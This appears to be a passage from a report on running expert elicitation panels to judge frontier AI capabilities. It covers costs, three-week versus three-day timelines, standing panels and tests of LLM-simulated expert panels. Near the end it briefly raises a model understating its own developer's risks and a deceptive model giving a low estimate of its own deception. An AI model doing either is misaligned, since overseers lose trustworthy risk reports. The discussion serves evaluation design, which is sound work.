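Published elicitations have taken from a few weeks to several years, while Anthropic alone now finishes a new model about every five weeks. Much of an elicitation is spent waiting for experts to accept an invitation or return a form, so a developer can shorten the process without giving them less time to think. But some of the fastest ways to shorten it remove the steps that make the result useful.

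### What past studies took

Cooke and Goossens report that most of the Classical Model studies they reviewed took one to three person-months, or roughly 160 to 480 hours of work, including time spent writing calibration questions. They concede that a full study "is not cheap". A single person-month of work can take half a year of calendar time if the experts live in four countries and have other jobs.

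Estimates for Delphi studies usually give calendar time. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, cite three to four months for a study with three rounds, and add that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Nuclear studies take much longer. NUREG-1150 involved several hundred experts over multiple years, and the Swiss PEGASOS project took about five years from the regulator's order to the last elicitation meeting.

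IDEA can be cheaper because experts can take part remotely, which Hemming and colleagues say makes it feasible "on a modest budget". The number of questions affects the cost more than travel does. Hanea and colleagues repeat the advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, but note that nobody has properly measured how answer quality declines beyond that. At 20 a day, each expert on SaferAI's ransomware panel would have needed five days for two rounds of about 50 estimates each. For nine experts, that is 45 days of skilled work.

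Murray and colleagues saved some of this effort by not asking about any step of an attack that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. The rule is sensible because AI could raise the chance of success at such a step by a factor of at most 1.18. An analyst should still count the omitted steps, since five of them could together raise the overall chance by a factor of up to 2.25.

Calibration questions can add months to an elicitation. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, struggled to write questions about the Great Barrier Reef that could be answered within three to six months, even though scientists monitor it closely. The scoring software was also slow to use. They mention two studies of the North American Great Lakes that justified the extra expense by the value of the fisheries and the risk of lawsuits. A developer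 deciding about a weapons capability has at least as good a reason to pay for calibration.

Even without calibration questions, someone has to send the forms, chase late answers and keep track of versions. In *IDEAcology*, Courtney Jones, Geange and colleagues call structured protocols "administratively heavy" and offer software that manages an IDEA elicitation. Such software can save a facilitator time, but it doesn't shorten the wait for busy experts to answer.

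### A new model every five weeks

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic assessed the capabilities of at least seven models: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If it had started a three-round Delphi study for Opus 4.6 in February, the results would have come in May or June, after Anthropic had assessed at least one stronger model. OpenAI took only 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra had met the Critical threshold to concluding that it had.

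Outside reviewers have the same difficulty. METR began its review of the Opus 4.6 survey on 6 March. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. METR published them on 8 May, nine weeks after starting. By then Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly excludes.

METR had its list of disagreements, the part that could have changed a decision, after 19 days. Drafting and a publication review took the remaining weeks. Anthropic could have removed sensitive details or vetoed the document during that review, but did neither. A developer in a hurry could ask its reviewer to send objections directly to whoever decides on the release, and to publish the polished version later.

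METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 more quickly. It published the review on 12 March, 29 days after the report's date, even though Anthropic had sent METR a revised version on 3 March.

Reviewers can also assess a period instead of a single model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Readers know which weeks the conclusions cover, and one exercise covers four companies, but the conclusions still become outdated quickly. Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz remarked that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while".

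A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A developer that allowed the full 30 days could run a three-week elicitation in the same period. Starting earlier, on a nearly finished version of the model, would be better. Otherwise the panel gives its estimate after the company has set a launch date, when everyone involved knows that a high estimate could delay it.

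### What eight experts would cost

Suppose a developer wants one judgment about a model's capabilities. Eight experts work 14 hours each, and two facilitators, who also do the analyst's job, work 60 hours each, for a total of 232 hours. The breakdown below is illustrative.

| Who | Task | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert | Training | 1 |
| | Reading the evidence | 3 |
| | Using the model | 3 |
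| | Answering ten calibration questions | 2 |
| | Answering four target questions, with reasons | 2 |
| | Discussion | 2 |
| | Final estimates | 1 |
| Two facilitators together | Drafting and piloting the target questions | 30 |
| | Recruiting experts and arranging access | 20 |
| | Finding and checking calibration questions | 20 |
| | Running the sessions and querying answers | 20 |
| | Calculating the result | 10 |
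| | Writing the record | 20 |

Cooke and Goossens advise against sessions longer than half a day and find that people tire after two hours, so the experts should answer the two sets of questions on different days.

If experts charge $300 an hour and facilitators $150, the work costs $51,600. That leaves out spare experts, an outside reviewer and the staff who set up secure access to the model. Even double that cost would not be a serious obstacle for a company that trains frontier models. At $51,600 per model, the work would cost about $361,000 for seven models.

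The budget is small mainly because it has only four target questions. Collecting 50 estimates per round, as SaferAI did, would by itself take eight experts about 320 hours over two rounds. A developer that wants a quick answer should therefore cut questions before cutting experts or rounds.

### Three weeks or three days

The same panel can work to a long or a short calendar. The days below are working days.

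| Step | Three weeks | Three days |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule and questions | Days 1–3, including a pilot | Ready in advance; small changes on the morning of day 1 |
| Panel and declarations of interest | Days 1–4 | Standing panel; updated declarations on day 1 |
| Training and calibration questions | Days 5–6 | Completed months earlier |
| Reading and using the model | Days 6–8 | Afternoon of day 1 |
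| First estimates | Day 9 | Morning of day 2 |
| Queries, feedback sheet, reviewer's comments | Days 10–11 | Midday on day 2 |
| Discussion | Day 12 | Afternoon of day 2 |
| Final estimates | Day 13 | Morning of day 3 |
| Calculation and independent check | Day 14 | Midday on day 3 |
| Decision | Day 15, with the full record | Afternoon of day 3; full record a week later |

Recruiting experts would probably take longer than even the longer calendar allows. Most of the experts SaferAI approached did not take part, and few people can clear 14 hours at four days' notice. The developer would need a list of people who had already agreed in principle to take part and signed confidentiality agreements.

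In the three-day version, each expert might work 8 hours and each facilitator 24, for a total of 112 hours. The biggest drawback is probably that experts get less experience with the model. An expert who has one afternoon to review the evidence and try the model may miss some of its capabilities and so estimate the risk too low. A company that releases the model based on that estimate may learn of those capabilities only after customers find them.

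The panel also loses the chance to gather more evidence. Suppose the experts learn during discussion that they disagree because nobody has tested whether the model can plan around a failed experiment. On the longer calendar, someone could run that test overnight and delay the final estimates by a day, but on the shorter one the experts have to guess. The reviewer also has an hour or two to object instead of two days, and nobody has piloted that morning's changes to the questions.

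These losses matter less if the developer uses the short version cautiously. A three-day result could be enough to trigger stronger safeguards, but not to rule them out unless the pooled chance is far below the limit. With a limit of 20%, a three-day result of 25% would trigger stronger safeguards. At 15%, the developer would keep its existing precautions while the panel finished the longer version. A result of 1% might be low enough to rule out stronger safeguards without the longer version.

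### Work to do before the model exists

A standing panel, tested in advance, saves the most time. In the budget above, recruitment, training and calibration questions account for 64 of the 232 hours. Doing that work once, instead of repeating it for each of seven models, would cut the total from 1,624 hours to 1,240. The saving in calendar time is larger, because those tasks fill most of the first week. The Montserrat scientists could respond to sudden changes in the volcano partly because their committee already existed.

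A standing panel needs more members than the developer needs on the day. If each member has a 60% chance of being free at short notice, a pool of eight will supply about five people. A pool of 18 will supply at least eight about 94% of the time, assuming that members' absences are unrelated. They won't be entirely unrelated, since many academics are away in August. Cooke and Goossens similarly advise against designing meetings so that the study fails if one person can't attend.

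The panel can also give conditional estimates before the model exists. In January, the experts might estimate how likely a factor of two or more would be if the next model reproduced none, some or most of ten recent research papers. When the result arrives in March, the analyst can look up the answer in minutes. This works for one or two tests, but three tests with three possible results each produce 27 combinations. Four target questions would then require 108 estimates from every expert, which would take more than five days at 20 a day.

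As with the virology test, the experts may no longer accept their January figure once they see the model, so the facilitator should at least call them to ask whether they still accept it. If nobody has time for a call, the record should describe the estimate as a forecast about a hypothetical model.

A developer could also convene the panel only for models near a threshold. Anthropic judged three of its seven models by comparison with stronger ones. If those comparisons were sound, it would have needed a full panel for only the other four, which would have taken 928 hours instead of 1,624. But deciding whether a model is near a threshold is itself a capability judgment, so a developer could avoid any inconvenient panel by deciding that the model was not near. The developer should commit to a mechanical trigger, such as a test score, and also let any panel member or outside reviewer call a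 meeting.

An update is cheaper than a fresh study because the experts review only what has changed. But people who see their old answers tend to stay close to them, and small changes can add up unnoticed. If the pooled estimate goes from 10% to 13%, then 16%, then 19%, each update looks minor, but the estimate has nearly doubled. The analyst should compare every update with the last full study, and the developer should pay for a new full study after a set number of updates or whenever the threshold changes.

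### Language models as simulated experts

The fastest option is to replace the human experts with a simulated panel. An analyst gives a language model several personas, which are descriptions of imaginary experts such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, and the model answers each question once as each persona. Lorenz and Fritz use a fuller version, in which another copy of the model acts as a Delphi facilitator and the personas revise their estimates after its feedback.

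Lorenz and Fritz put the questions from SaferAI's ransomware study to simulated panels in about 11 minutes, whereas Murray and colleagues wrote that the human process took "weeks or months". The simulation cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The saving is so large that some developers will be tempted to use simulated panels even if they are inaccurate.

SaferAI ran its own comparison of simulated and human experts because its full set of attack models needed thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 take on five expert personas and give estimates in a single round, after finding that a second round made little difference. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacks, were often lower, by up to 70%.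 When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the human experts' figure for the extra damage was sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

The simulated experts also varied less than the humans. They sometimes expected less damage from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one limited to an easier task. That makes no sense, because under the instructions the more capable AI could do everything up to the harder task.

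In two of the nine scenarios, the calculated damage fell when criminals gained access to the AI of the time. The simulated experts had argued that such tools would get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall came from the width of their ranges. Suppose the original range for attacks per group has a minimum of 5, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 155. SaferAI's formula gives a mean of (5 + 4 × 20 + 155) / 6, or 40. If a simulated expert keeps 20 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 15 and 25, the mean drops to 20, which halves the calculated damage.

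### How well the estimates hold up

Nobody knows the true answers to most of these questions, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that a reliable estimator ought to pass. Its estimates should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and they should improve when it receives relevant evidence. The researchers treated agreement with human panels only as supporting evidence, since humans can be wrong.

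To test accuracy, the researchers used published results from three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed five personas the other agents' results, and asked for the missing figure. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. When the researchers asked the models to recall scores on one of the task sets without any context, the errors were about three to four times as large as in the main experiment, so the models weren't just remembering the answers.

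The evidence test went well on the same tasks. On two of the three sets, the estimates were useless when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, but closely related to the truth when they revealed the names.

These are good results, but filling a gap in a table is much easier than judging a new capability. On one set of tasks, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent the panel could see. A developer's newest model is usually in that position. The personas' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the test, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals.

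How closely a model matches human estimates depends on which people it is compared with. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated the chance that someone could develop malware with help from AIs of different abilities. The panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel, so it must have been far from the other. Few studies measure whether a second panel would give the same answer as the first, and the size of the gap in this one is discouraging.

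In the repeat of the ransomware study, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but disagreed widely about quantities. These are the median final estimates for criminals whose AI could solve the hardest task:

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attacks per group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
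| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate of the total, but Opus 4.1's total is nearly 19 times GPT-5.1's. It is also far above the human total, whereas SaferAI had found that Sonnet 4.5's estimates tended to be too low. Because the direction of the error changes from model to model, an analyst can't correct simulated panels with a standard adjustment. The written reasons don't help much either, since both models' reasons included the same limits on crime, such as police action and a crowded market, but their numbers were very different.

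Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Fritz is also an author of the SaferAI study, so a repeat by researchers with no connection to that study would be useful.

### When every expert makes the same mistake

One question in the ransomware study was about the average ransom. The information sheet gave a figure of $550,000 for victims who paid and said that 30% of victims paid. The human experts took the question to be about victims who paid. For each model, four of the five personas instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. If the analyst had then applied the 30% payment rate elsewhere in the calculation, the rate would have counted twice.

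The discussion made this worse for Opus 4.1. Only one of its personas had read the question as intended, and it had answered $575,000. After seeing the others' much lower estimates, it cut its own to $275,000 and explained that it had been "an outlier on the high side". In GPT-5.1's panel, the equivalent persona kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others had read the question differently. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

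Five personas running on the same model provide little more independent judgment than one expert. In the first round, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. If the personas' errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging five of them would reduce the typical error by only 4%. Using several companies' models helps more than adding personas, though models trained on much the same text will still share some mistakes.

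An auditor should therefore look at the spread of a simulated panel's first-round answers and the disagreement between models, as Lorenz and Fritz recommend, and ignore the narrow spread of the final answers.

The ransom question also suggests that simulated panels are useful for piloting questions. For about $11, an analyst can find out that a question has two readings before paying eight experts to answer it. The analyst should save the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their stated reasons, because only the step-by-step reasoning showed the multiplication in Opus 4.1's case.

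### Rerunning the panel, and choosing who runs it

A simulated panel is easy to repeat with new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz did this for a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. They gave GPT-5.1 a few years of measurements taken after the original study, and its median estimates fell by 11 to 28%. For 2300, under strong warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The measurements showed the ice sheets losing mass at close to their earlier rate, so it is doubtful that they justify such a large change in a forecast for 2300. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change is right. Estimates should change with new evidence, but this test can't show whether they changed too much.

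Reruns help an auditor only if the same model is still available. Companies withdraw old models, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. Open-weight models avoid the withdrawal problem because anyone can download and keep them. Two of them, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the commercial models at estimating hidden test scores, but both came out after those tests, so some of the answers may have been in their training data.

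Cheap reruns also make it easier to steer the result. For about $1,100, a developer could run a hundred versions of its questions on GPT-5.1 and file the one with the lowest estimate. The developer should give an outsider the exact prompts, the model version and the number of planned runs before the first run, and should report every run.

Having a model judge its own developer is riskier still. A company decides how its model talks about safety, so the model might understate the risks of the company's products even if no one intended it to. The existing studies don't settle this, because their questions were about criminals using AI in general. Researchers could start by checking in the hidden-score data whether Claude rates agents built on Claude more favorably than GPT-5.1 does. Asking a model how likely it is to deceive its developer is circular, because a deceptive model would have good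 reason to give a low number.

Using another company's model removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may mean sending confidential test results to a competitor. An open-weight model running on the developer's own computers avoids that problem, and an outside reviewer could choose the model.

For now, simulated experts' estimates should not count toward the pooled probability for a capability call, but they can be a useful check. If the human panel's first estimates average 17% and the simulated panel gives 35%, the facilitator should find out why before anyone gives a final answer. The experts should see the simulated figure only after submitting their first estimates.
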